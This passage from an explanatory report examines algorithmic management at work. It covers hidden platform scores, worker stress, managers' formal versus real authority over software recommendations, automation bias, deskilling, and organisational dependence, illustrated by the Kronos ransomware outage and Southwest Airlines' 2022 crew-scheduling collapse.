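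Many firms would want a manager to review the software's ratings, but this can bring back favouritism. BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes a controlled experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys. When managers could choose whether to follow the software's recommended ratings, their wish to protect workplace relationships brought back the bias the software was supposed to remove.

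Taking away the manager's choice also has a drawback, because she may know that Eli had the difficult calls last week. Peru's environmental agency probably lost that kind of knowledge when software assigned its cases. The case for automated scoring is therefore strongest where the work is much the same for everyone and the employer can measure most of what matters. It is weak for the call centre, where a consistent formula would rank Dana above Eli every week.

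### Scores that workers can't work out

If workers game a score because they know its formula, an employer can try hiding the formula. Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, studied a freelance platform that did this. He drew on more than three years of interviews, archival data and his own observations as a registered user.

Rahman's *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021) describes a freelancing platform whose original ratings did little to help clients choose, because freelancers had found them easy to game and nearly everyone had close to five stars. The platform then introduced a score whose criteria it kept secret. After finishing a project, some freelancers saw their score rise, some saw it fall although nothing seemed to have gone wrong, and others saw no change. Even the most successful couldn't work out why. Freelancers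 who thought they had found the rule had trouble confirming it, because the algorithm had changed or other people's experience contradicted theirs. The platform offered no way to appeal or to learn more.

Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others cut back their use of the platform. Their reaction depended partly on how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their score had dropped. Freelancers who relied on it and had seen a drop tried to persuade clients to deal with them off the platform, which could get their accounts suspended. Those who relied on it less looked for work on other sites, but no other site offered the same access to clients. Both responses could hurt the platform, which earned nothing from deals made elsewhere.

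Rahman calls this form of control an invisible cage because workers can't predict the criteria for success or when those criteria will change. In his earlier dissertation, *Invisible cages*, he called the workers' behaviour "superstitious reactivity" because they could never verify whether their actions had affected their success.

The hidden score was better than the old ratings at distinguishing between freelancers, which was the platform's aim, but it was worse at directing them. Foodora's couriers could tell from the formula what they were supposed to do, whereas a freelancer who doesn't know what lowered her score can't do more of what the platform wants. She can only become more cautious, and the platform may lose work it would have liked her to do. Rahman studied only one platform, so he can't show how often freelancers elsewhere react in these ways. The secrecy is common, though.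 Bellesia (2023), in *Algorithms and their Affordances*, describes scores on online labour platforms generally as summaries of past work and client reviews whose full calculation workers can't see.

### Stress and health

*Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti, Jelenko and colleagues, 2026), an editorial in the *Scandinavian Journal of Work, Environment & Health*, summarises research on how algorithmic management affects workers' health. It draws on a review of 39 studies published from 2022 to 2024, 33 of them peer-reviewed. The review was not fully systematic, and the report that presented it had not been peer-reviewed.

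The editorial explains the risk through a standard idea in occupational health, that work becomes harmful when its demands exceed the resources workers have to meet them, such as control over how they work and support from colleagues. According to Bowdler and colleagues, algorithmic management often raises the demands and reduces the resources at once. Studies of platform workers consistently link algorithmic management to time pressure and stress. Other studies report that workers have less discretion and less time to talk to each other, and that they lose more autonomy when they can't understand the system or when it times them closely.

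In a survey of 27,250 workers across the EU, each one-unit increase in the intensity of algorithmic management was associated with 21% more psychosocial risks and 16.5% more health problems. In a 2023 survey of 5,141 workers in the Nordic countries, stress was nearly twice as high in workplaces that used algorithmic management intensively as in those that didn't use it.

These figures are associations, not causal estimates. Stressful workplaces may have adopted the software first, and stressed workers may be more likely to notice monitoring. Bowdler and colleagues call for studies that follow the same workers over time, which would help rule out these explanations. The surveys also measured algorithmic management as a whole, so they can't separate stress that comes from scores from stress that comes from, say, unpredictable shifts. A causal effect is plausible because the interviews and case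 studies describe how it would happen, but its size is unknown.

### Gaming, appeals and collective limits

People can change a score without changing the work it measures. Sellers on Amazon, Alibaba and eBay pay customers for good reviews and use fake accounts to leave bad ones for competitors, according to the Marxist Sociology Blog, and some YouTube creators buy views so that the site's software will treat their videos as popular. Eli might do something subtler, such as asking a caller with two questions to ring back about the second. These tactics help the people who use them but make the score less accurate, which is why Rahman's platform replaced its ratings with a secret formula.

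Contesting a score means trying to get someone to change the result or the rule. Jason Thatcher of the University of Colorado Boulder and four co-authors studied how people did this at Wikipedia, in a January 2026 article in *MIS Quarterly*. The university's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) summarises the work. The study concerns the 2010 introduction of ClueBot, a program that automatically removed edits it identified as vandalism, such as spam, profanity or deliberate falsehoods. At the time, it caught about 70% of vandalism. ClueBot could overrule the people whose work it judged, so it could delete something a volunteer had written in good faith.

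The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders during the bot's approval process. Contributors who objected to the bot's decisions couldn't alter the program, but they could appeal to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee could go back to the developers. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge it. Thatcher describes the process as a "bot-human-bot negotiation". The bot's error rate fell over time.

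The debates can show how people changed the bot's rules, but not how much the bot changed what people wrote or how many gave up editing. The contributors were volunteers, so they lost no income when an edit was deleted and could argue in public without risking a job. ClueBot is also much older and simpler than current AI systems. The episode is still a useful comparison with Rahman's case, because Wikipedia contributors had a committee that could order changes, while the freelancers had nobody to appeal to and had to guess, cut back or leave.

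Employees may have legal rights to contest a score, and in some countries they can also negotiate as a group over how employers use scores. Bowdler and colleagues cite a 2023 study of service workplaces in Germany and Norway by Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, in which workers' representatives negotiated limits on algorithmic control that protected privacy and discretion. Collective agreements can change things that an individual appeal usually can't. If Eli appealed his score of 34.6, the centre could check the arithmetic and find nothing wrong, whereas representatives could negotiate over the weights or stop the centre from using scores to distribute calls.

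The editorial rates this kind of direct involvement as more effective than transparency, although it says that explaining how a system works can help maintain trust and job satisfaction. The call centre shows the limits of transparency. Eli knows exactly how the centre calculates his score, but on his own he can use that knowledge only to close more calls.

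## Formal and real authority: who decides when a person must approve

Many employers that use software to assign or score work require a manager to approve the results, and in some cases the law requires it too. The manager formally has the final say, but how much she decides in practice depends largely on how much she knows about each case. Economists studied this problem in the 1990s for managers with human subordinates.

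### A superior who can refuse and a subordinate who knows more

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, while real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the right. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled how different people can hold each. In one of their examples, a large company's shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

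In the model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, or none. Each project brings the superior some profit and the subordinate some private benefit, such as lighter work or better career prospects. At first, the projects look alike to both, and some are bad enough that neither would want to pick at random. The superior then has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by making more effort.

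If the superior knows what the projects are worth, she picks the one she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite, and she accepts it because it is probably of some use to her and a project she picked blindly might be a disaster. If neither knows, they do nothing. If the superior knows in a share *E* of cases and the subordinate, independently, in a share *e*, then she decides *E* of the cases, he decides (1 − *E*)*e*, and (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) end without a project. With *E* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.9, she decides 10% of cases and he decides 81%, while 9% end without a project. She has all the formal authority, because she could have refused any of his proposals, but he has most of the real authority.

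Counting how often a superior overrules her subordinate would understate how often she decides for herself. Suppose only two projects are worth considering, and the two people prefer the same one 80% of the time. She knows what the projects are worth in 10% of cases, and he knows in 90%. She overrules him only when both know and they disagree, which happens in 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.8% of cases. Somebody reading the approval records would see her accept nearly everything, and couldn't tell that she had made up her own mind in 10% of cases. Aghion and Tirole add that such counts leave out the projects a subordinate never proposes because he expects a refusal.

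The model also explains why a good subordinate makes his superior less likely to check. Let *B* be her profit from her own favourite project and *αB* her average profit from his. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Each small increase in *E* gains her (1 − *αe*)*B* times the increase. If *α* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.9, that multiplier is 0.28*B*. If *e* were 0.5, meaning that the subordinate knew the projects' value only half the time, the multiplier would be 0.6*B*, and his superior would gain more than twice as much from looking into the projects herself.

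A superior also checks less when she is short of time. If she has many subordinates, she has little attention for each of them, and an urgent decision leaves her little time to investigate. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she may do best not to check at all. Outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only after the thesis is finished usually have no choice but to accept it.

Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in this loss of control. Subordinates who expect to be overruled have less reason to look for good projects, so they show more initiative when their superior interferes less. In the model, the best-run organisation always overloads its managers to some extent, because a manager with no time to interfere can credibly promise not to.

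### When the proposer is software

Suppose Fay, a manager at the repair company that employs Ana, Ben and Cho, must approve every assignment before the technicians see it. The software has compared all the possible assignments using current traffic, while Fay has only a line of text on her screen. She is in the position of the superior with a low *E*, so she will usually approve. The software can have this influence without wanting anything or knowing that it is making proposals to a manager. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) makes the same point more generally, that machine outputs can gain authority through delegation and organisational rules even if the system doesn't understand its role.

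The subordinate's private benefit is harder to apply to dispatch software, which gains nothing by sending Ana to job 3. When a proposal differs from what Fay would have wanted, either the software has made an error or somebody has given it an objective that she doesn't share. Head office may have set it to minimise the longest trip, for example, when she cares more about total time. If she approves without looking, the people who chose the objective hold much of the real authority, even though they may never see an individual assignment.

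The argument for overloading managers is also much weaker, because being overruled by Fay doesn't make software search less carefully. A company that gives her 600 approvals a day may save on managers, but it loses her judgement and the software won't search any more carefully.

Fay's job is also harder because software usually returns an answer, however little information it has, unless its developers have given it a way to abstain. Peru's environmental agency got case lists from its software even for analysts the agency had not yet hired. In the model, by contrast, a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it, since a random project could hurt him as well. Some of the 9% of cases that would end without a project in the model may therefore reach Fay as proposals that look as well founded as the rest.

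### What Fay needs in order to overrule it

Fay has real power to override the software only if she has time to examine an assignment before it takes effect, information that bears on whether it is a good one, the competence to judge that information, and the freedom to disagree without a penalty. If one of these is missing, she may still have the right to refuse, but she will seldom be able to use it well. Herrmann (2026) sets similar requirements in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*. He argues that workers can't exercise oversight unless they can see what they and others have done, what they could do next, and which methods and tools are available. He also considers the freedom to decide what happens to an AI system's output to be part of having control.

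With 600 approvals in a seven-hour day, Fay has 42 seconds for each. What she can do in that time depends on what the screen shows her. Aghion and Tirole distinguish "hard" information, which a superior can verify, from "soft" information, which the superior can only treat as a suggestion. An instruction to send Ana to job 3 is soft. If the screen also showed the predicted travel times and the next-best assignment, Fay could compare them with what she knows about the roads. She would still have to know the roads, though, and she may forget them if she only approves assignments.

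Having to fill in a form can be enough to deter someone from disagreeing. Suppose Fay, like the recruiting director's team, has to explain in writing why she disagrees. She thinks there is a 70% chance that a different assignment would save the technicians 20 minutes and a 30% chance that it would take them 20 minutes longer. On average, her change would save 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8 minutes. If the explanation takes her 10 minutes to write, she will approve an assignment that she thinks is probably wrong.

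The company might also question her when an override goes badly, but not when an approval does. She then has to be even more certain before she disagrees, and the recommendation becomes a default that protects anyone who follows it from blame.

Making it harder to disagree is sometimes reasonable. Aghion and Tirole discuss an arrangement where a subordinate may go ahead without approval and his superior can stop him only with great difficulty. She then steps in when the potential loss is large and lets small disagreements go. Requiring managers to explain why they overruled the software can have the same effect and can discourage them from acting on a whim or doing favours, but the effort has to be in proportion to the decision. Ten minutes of writing is a lot for an assignment that might save 20 minutes, but very little for a hire who might stay for years. A company that wanted reasons without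 favouring the software could also ask managers to explain a random sample of their approvals.

A manager who approves most things unread may still have real authority. Aghion and Tirole distinguish a superior who rubber-stamps from one who could intervene but leaves minor matters to her subordinates, partly to encourage them. Fay might approve routine repairs in bulk and spend her time on jobs at hospitals. To do that, she has to know which cases matter before she opens them. If the software also chooses which cases to flag, she depends on it to identify which of its own decisions she should question.

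### When an override makes things worse

Meeting the four conditions gives Fay control, but it doesn't guarantee better decisions. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 decisions by software that gets 95% of them right. She corrects 25 of the 50 errors, but she also wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 correct decisions, or 28.5 on average. That leaves 946.5 correct decisions, slightly fewer than the 950 the company would have had without her.

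The same reviewer would be very useful with worse software:

| Software's accuracy | Errors she corrects | Correct decisions she overturns | Correct before review | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75 | 25.5 | 850 | 899.5 |
| 95% | 25 | 28.5 | 950 | 946.5 |
| 99% | 5 | 29.7 | 990 | 965.3 |

If the software's accuracy is *a*, she catches a share *c* of its errors, and she overturns a share *f* of its correct decisions, her review helps only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *fa*. For this reviewer, the break-even accuracy is about 94%. If the company bought better software, she could start adding more errors than she corrected without getting any worse at her job, unless she also became slower to disagree.

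The table treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the software's errors include missed gas leaks, and each does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary change, then at 95% accuracy she prevents far more harm by catching 25 errors than she causes by spoiling 28.5 decisions.

The company couldn't decide whether to keep her from the share of decisions she overrides. When the AI system is 95% accurate, she overrides 53.5 decisions in 1,000, and a perfect reviewer would override 50. To distinguish her from a perfect reviewer, the company has to find out how the decisions turned out, and it often can't do that for the option nobody chose.

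### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) followed hiring outcomes on a large scale, at 15 firms that recruited for the same low-skilled service job, which resembled data entry or call centre work. The firms had adopted an online test covering computer skills, personality and cognitive ability, among other things. An algorithm scored each applicant green, yellow or red, based on which answers had best predicted success in the job. The firms encouraged their recruiting managers to use the scores but let them hire whom they preferred.

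The main concern was how long workers stayed. Half of those who had left did so within 99 days, and the firms had paid for weeks of training. Different locations introduced the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, which suggests that the scores contained useful information.

The researchers then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Across 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job stays 6% to 7% shorter, even among managers at the same location. Where Hoffman and colleagues had data on hourly output, they found no sign that exceptions raised it, so higher productivity did not appear to make up for the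 shorter stays.

Some applicants whom managers had passed over got a job at the same firm in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4% longer than those yellows, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers did not decide at random who could make exceptions. The data also didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The result held in applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers overruled the test partly because of bias or mistakes, not only because they knew something it had missed. These managers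 had interviews and résumés to go on and were free to disagree with the test, but they generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which of their exceptions had been wrong.

Judges in the United States show a similar pattern. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examined bail decisions, which determine whether defendants go free before trial. When judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. An employer whose managers varied this much in skill would want to identify those who do at least as well as the algorithm before taking the power to override away from everyone.

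The experiment by Ferreira and Cermeño León appears to contradict this, because managers at Peru's environmental agency did better than the case-assignment software. But the managers assigned cases from scratch, without seeing the software's recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether they would have rejected the right ones.

Managers at a large retailer did see the predictions. According to *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a short research summary, they improved the retailer's forecasts by overriding the model when it had little past data or when conditions were very uncertain. Overrides could do harm when managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. These improvements fit the Peruvian result, because in both cases the managers' advantage came from information missing from the records. The hiring test covered a standard job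 for which the testing company had plenty of past results, and a manager's impression from an interview had less to add.

### What packers changed by disobeying

Workers also depart from a system's instructions, often without any formal right. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied packers in Alibaba's warehouses, where software told them which box to use for each order and in what sequence to pack the items. The packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and on average this slowed packing.

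Sun and colleagues identify two reasons packers departed from the software's instructions. In some cases the packer had information the software lacked and found a better solution. In others the instructions were too awkward to follow exactly, or the packer didn't want to. A box that the items almost fill is efficient by volume but can be hard for a person to pack.

The researchers left packers free to switch boxes. They trained a model to predict when a packer was likely to switch to a larger one, and had the software adjust its instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised test, the rate of switching to larger boxes for these packages fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

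The override rate fell partly because the software had moved towards what the packers already did, so the drop is not clear evidence that they had become more obedient. Nobody had asked the packers for their views, but their overrides together changed the instructions. In that limited sense they had some real authority over packing without any formal authority. That authority depended on the company treating overrides as information, when it could just as easily have recorded them as faults in each packer's score.

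### Better software and less attentive reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking it properly. It can come from habit or too much trust, but a reviewer can also have sensible reasons for it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out these reasons in a model that resembles the superior's choice of how much to investigate. A reviewer can accept the software's answer or work to find the right one, and she does the work only if the risk of a mistake outweighs the effort.

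Suppose checking always reveals the right answer, and she dislikes it as much as a 10% risk of being wrong. If the software is right 80% of the time, she checks every case and makes no mistakes. If the company switches to software that is right 92% of the time, she stops checking, and 8% of her decisions are wrong. The better software has led to worse decisions, which will improve again only as the software gets closer to perfect. The company may regret this more than she does, since she saves the effort of checking and the company bears most of the harm from the errors.

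Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, using prediction models that software engineers had built for a study published in 2020. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew how good the applicants were. He randomly assigned recruiters to get recommendations from a perfect model, one that was about 85% accurate, one that was about 75% accurate, or no model. They knew how accurate their model was, practised with it on eight applications, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

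Recruiters with the 85% model followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75% model. They were also less accurate, but this difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not for the choice of whether to interview.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the accuracy of the interview decisions from the paper's regression results and drew a very different lesson:

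| Recommendations | Model alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Less accurate model | 75% | 75.4% |
| More accurate model | 85% | 74.4% |

On these figures, the better model would have got about 850 of 1,000 applications right, and the recruiters who used it got 744 right. They must have overturned at least 106 of its correct recommendations, and more if they also corrected any of its errors. Collins argues that for simple predictions like these, employers should leave the recruiters out. Dell'Acqua suggests designing AI tools that keep people attentive, which might mean using a less accurate model.

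The figures support Collins for this task. The model in which better software leads to worse decisions assumes that people who make an effort find the right answer or come close, but recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. More attention would have helped only if it had also made them better judges of mathematical ability. Recruiters with the better software relied on it more than their colleagues relied on the worse software, but they still overruled it too often. A reviewer can therefore check the software's recommendations too little and still overrule too many of them.

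Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy between the two groups would replicate. The recruiters' instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage, describing one model as performing "very well" and the other "well", and the difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant. He is more confident about the findings on time and effort, which matter most for Fay. They suggest that an employer that installs better software will get less checking from the same managers unless it changes something else about their work.

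According to Herrmann, an organisation can respond by using only systems that have proved highly reliable, or by using less reliable ones and giving people the autonomy to supervise them strictly. He notes that too little trust in a system wastes its output and too much can lead to serious harm. The difficult cases lie between these two approaches, where the software is right so often that checking seems pointless but still makes enough mistakes that somebody should check it.

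### Managers who pass decisions on

Some middle managers do little more than relay a system's decisions. They tell staff what the software has assigned them or how it has ranked them, and have little power to change either. The supervisors who told the slowest tenth of workers in an Amazon warehouse to hurry were relaying decisions in this way, as were the bank employees who had to explain loan decisions that software had made.

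Few managers seem to do nothing but relay a system's decisions. Even at Amazon, later fieldwork found that supervisors' opinions still counted. Most managers in the OECD's survey were pleased with their software, but the survey included software that only supplies information, so it can't show how managers fare when a system assigns the work and they announce it.

Aghion and Tirole offer a reason why companies have had middle managers. Owners often leave layoffs and discipline to managers whose aims lie between the owners' and the workers'. Such a manager won't pursue the owners' interests as far as the owners would, and workers who know this are more willing to take the job and show initiative. If Fay can only pass on assignments, she no longer offers the technicians that protection, and head office's objective applies to them directly.

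This protection also leaves room for favouritism. A manager who can make an exception for Cho can also make one for a friend, as the Alibaba pickers may have suspected of their human distributor. When managers can only pass on the system's decisions, they can grant neither favours nor reasonable exceptions.

Relaying probably also reduces what a manager knows. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate shares information with his superior only if he expects to benefit from her being better informed. Cho might tell Fay that the road to job 3 floods after heavy rain if she could send somebody else or change the route. If she can't, Cho has no reason to mention it. After a year of this, Fay might have so little information of her own that she would approve nearly everything even if the company gave her back the power to refuse.

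Herrmann describes a more active role for people in this position. His examples come from predictive maintenance, in which AI systems estimate when machines will need repair. In some organisations, specialists interpret the system's output together, adapt how they work, and refine the rules the system follows. Fay could do something similar by collecting the technicians' objections and taking the recurring ones to whoever maintains the dispatch software. Correcting the predicted travel time on a road that floods would then help more than overriding the same bad assignment every time it rained.

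Fay's job title wouldn't reveal which of these roles she had. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at whom people in an organisation court, because they take their requests to whoever has real authority. If the technicians still ask Fay for an early finish on Friday, they think she can arrange it. They have concluded that she can't if they have given up asking and instead swap theories about which jobs to accept so that the app won't send them work that afternoon.

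## Dependence: what an organisation can still do without the system

After a year of passing on the dispatch software's assignments, Fay might know too little to disagree with it or to send the technicians out herself on a morning when it failed. Dependence is the output an organisation would lose if it had to do without a system today. To measure it, the organisation can switch the system off, or imagine doing so, and count what people still get done with whatever they have left, such as pencil and paper or an older program.

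### The withdrawal test

Suppose an office makes 100 staff rosters a day by hand. It buys scheduling software and makes 300. Three years later the software fails, and the staff can make only 40 a day by hand.

| | Rosters by hand | Rosters with software | Gain over the old method | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week with the software | 100 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Three years later | 40 | 300 | 200 | 260 |

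The gain is still 200 rosters a day, but the dependence has grown to 260 because the office can now make 60 fewer by hand than it used to. A manager who remembers only the old manual output would expect to lose 1,000 rosters in a five-day failure, but the office would lose 1,300.

The shortfall of 60 rosters may come from staff cuts rather than lost skill. If five clerks used to make 20 rosters each and only two remain, the office can now make 40, even if both clerks are as skilled as before. Training would help an office whose clerks had forgotten how to make rosters, but it would do little for this one.

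Dependence is different from how often a system is used. People may open a room-booking program fifty times a day and lose almost nothing without it, while a payroll program that runs once a week can be very hard to replace. Dependence is also different from trust, which is a belief about how well a system works. An employer can stop trusting a system and still depend on it just as much.

The word "today" matters too, because an office with a year's notice could hire clerks or buy another program. Without notice, it must rely on the abilities it has kept. It can lose them when skills fade, the manual procedure disappears, no one sees the whole process any more, or only the supplier can change the system.

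### Skills that fade without practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how people who monitor automated industrial plants lose their skills. An experienced controller changes a setting with a few well-timed actions, and the plant moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots and then overcorrects, so the output swings back and forth. This timing deteriorates without practice, so someone who has monitored an automated plant for years may have become a beginner again. She will probably have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

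Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall quickly only what they use often. A controller also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Staff who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. Someone called in suddenly has no time for that. Bainbridge's examples came mostly from process control, but she thought similar points applied to scheduling.

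The loss can stay hidden for years because the first people to oversee an automated system have usually done the work by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that systems overseen by these people were "riding on their skills", which later staff can't be expected to have. In the roster office, the clerks who could make 100 a day would eventually retire, and their successors might never have made one.

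One remedy Bainbridge considered was to let people control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. If the office did this for half an hour of an eight-hour day, it would make about 6 rosters in that time instead of 19, a loss of about 12.5 rosters a day. If this practice were enough to keep the clerks able to make 100 rosters a day by hand, the office would make 60 more rosters on each day that the software was down. The practice would then increase the total number of rosters only if the software failed on more than about 17% of all days. But a roster for an emergency ward during a breakdown may be worth far more than an extra one on a normal day. If it were worth 50 times as much, the practice would be worthwhile if the software failed for more than about a day and a half a year.

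People who work with very reliable software get hardly any practice at coping without it. For this reason, Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

There is still little direct evidence that AI causes such a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that provides it, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. The study concerned colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI software that helps to detect adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done *without* the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

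Nineteen experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the system's introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true loss could be anywhere from small to very large.

The comparison was observational, so patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed with the season. The association remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. A comparison with similar centres that didn't introduce AI during the same months would have been a better test. The study also can't show whether the endoscopists would recover their earlier detection rate with practice.

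This study measured the equivalent of the fall from 100 to 40 in the roster example, not the dependence of 260. To calculate dependence, researchers would also need the detection rate with the software switched on. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) reports that randomised trials have consistently found that the software raises detection while endoscopists are using it. The evidence from ordinary practice is less clear, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective Norwegian trial of how often endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm, cites real-world studies that question the benefit. If both the benefit and the loss are real, an endoscopist could find more adenomas than before with the software and fewer than before without it.

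### When the manual procedure has gone

Organisations seldom switch off an important system to see how they manage without it, but accidents and attacks sometimes disable one. Three such failures in the United States between 2021 and 2024 are natural experiments on dependence. All three involved scheduling and timekeeping systems rather than modern AI models, so they are evidence about losing software that organises work, not about how AI fails.

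On 11 December 2021, the company behind Kronos, a widely used brand of workforce software, told customers about a ransomware attack, in which criminals block access to data and demand payment. The attack disabled a service that employers used to track hours, schedule shifts and prepare pay. *Hackers disrupt payroll for thousands of employers* (Sullivan, 2022) reported that it affected about eight million employees. Many hospitals depended on Kronos for all three tasks, according to the American Hospital Association's *Kronos ransomware attack impacting hospitals and health systems* (2021).

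UMass Memorial Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts, had to pay more than 16,000 people that Thursday without knowing what hours they had worked. Its chief financial officer, Sergio Melgar, described the problem to the trade publication HR Dive in an interview carried by Cybersecurity Dive. Employees normally clocked in, Kronos collected their hours, and the group's own system issued the payments. The payment system still worked, so UMass copied its most recent complete payroll, adjusted it for people who had joined or left, and paid everyone else as if they had worked the same hours again.

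About two-thirds of the staff were paid by the hour, many with overtime or extra money for certain shifts, so a copied week's pay was often wrong. Employees wrote their hours on paper, mainly so that officials could correct the mistakes later. One of the unions said staff had reported more than 11,000 pay errors by 4 January. The first payroll that Melgar considered clean was on 3 February, almost eight weeks after the attack.

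An organisation that still has its old procedure can manage much better without the system. WMATA OIG's *Audit of WMATA's Kronos Implementation Project* (2019) describes how Washington's transit agency suspended Kronos in July 2018 because of configuration and processing problems, and went back to its previous system and paper timesheets. Unlike UMass, the agency had an alternative readily available, since it was still introducing Kronos, and it could choose the day of the switch.

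The evidence from Kronos is stronger on pay than on scheduling. One of the products that failed helped hospitals manage complicated round-the-clock schedules. Ward managers could presumably still phone a nurse and ask her to come in, but without the usual records they would have had to work out themselves who was due on which shift and who had already worked too much. The hospital association's John Riggi warned that managers who helped with timesheets and payroll had less time for their clinical duties.

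The total cost is hard to put in dollars because much of it was this extra work and late wages, spread over thousands of employers. In Cleveland, administrative staff set up a "war room" to reconcile the pay of 8,000 city employees. More than a year after the attack, the City of Springfield's *Payroll Performance Audit* (2023) still listed discrepancies in sick leave and vacation hours from the outage.

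### Crews that nobody could place

Southwest Airlines still had its software when it lost control of its crew schedules in December 2022. On 21 December, a winter storm began to shut down Denver and Chicago Midway, the airline's two largest stations, where a quarter of its flight crews were based. Crews usually worked three days at a time across the network, so a crew that couldn't leave Denver on the first day left flights in other cities unstaffed on the second and third.

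In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, his Senate testimony as Southwest's chief operating officer, Watterson (2023) said the crew-scheduling software never stopped working. But schedulers had to keep crew assignments up to date, and last-minute cancellations came in faster than they could process them. Without current assignments, the software couldn't find crews for the uncovered flights. If 60 changes arrived every hour and the schedulers could process 40, they would be 200 changes behind after ten hours, and the software would be planning for crews who were no longer where the records showed them to be.

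No one could see the whole process. At the same hearing, Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, described two programs. One, the Baker, rearranged aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews. The other, SkySolver, assigned the crews, and its solutions could contradict the Baker's plan. Communication between the departments that used these programs also broke down.

When schedulers resorted to pencil and paper, they could not assign a pilot to a flight until they knew which city he was in, whether an aircraft would be there and how long he could still legally work. Schedulers had to get much of this information by telephone, and crews spent hours on hold. Meanwhile, between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were travelling as passengers, and the airline flew 517 empty flights to get planes and crews back into position. One pilot spent five days at work without flying a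 plane and ended up 1,000 miles from his base.

Southwest recovered by cutting its schedule by two-thirds for three days. This reduced the number of new changes and gave staff time to move crews and aircraft into position for the next schedule. Software probably let the airline run a larger network than even excellent schedulers could manage by hand, and some of its dependence came with that gain.

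The union had been warning about scheduling technology for years and blamed management for neglecting it, while Watterson put more weight on the exceptional weather. Both sides had an interest in their version, but both agreed that the volume of changes overwhelmed people and software. Murray pointed out that other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble, which suggests that how Southwest combined its systems and departments mattered more than that one program.

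The failure led to 16,900 cancelled flights and stranded over two million passengers, according to the Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). Passengers received more than $600 million in refunds and reimbursements. Southwest Airlines' *4th Quarter 2022 Financial Results* reports that the failure reduced that quarter's pre-tax result by about $800 million. These amounts may overlap, so adding them could overstate the cost.

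As part of the remedy, Southwest spent $112.4 million on its control centre, including on software that helps aircraft and crews recover from disruption. The Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) credited this spending in place of the last $11 million of the airline's fine. By then Southwest ranked third for punctuality among the ten largest American carriers, up from sixth in 2022. The new software should make another overload less likely. By the withdrawal test, though, it may also increase dependence, because it improves what the airline can do with software but not what it can do without it. Watterson also described a group of extra staff who can step in when a backlog starts to form, which would help with or without the software.

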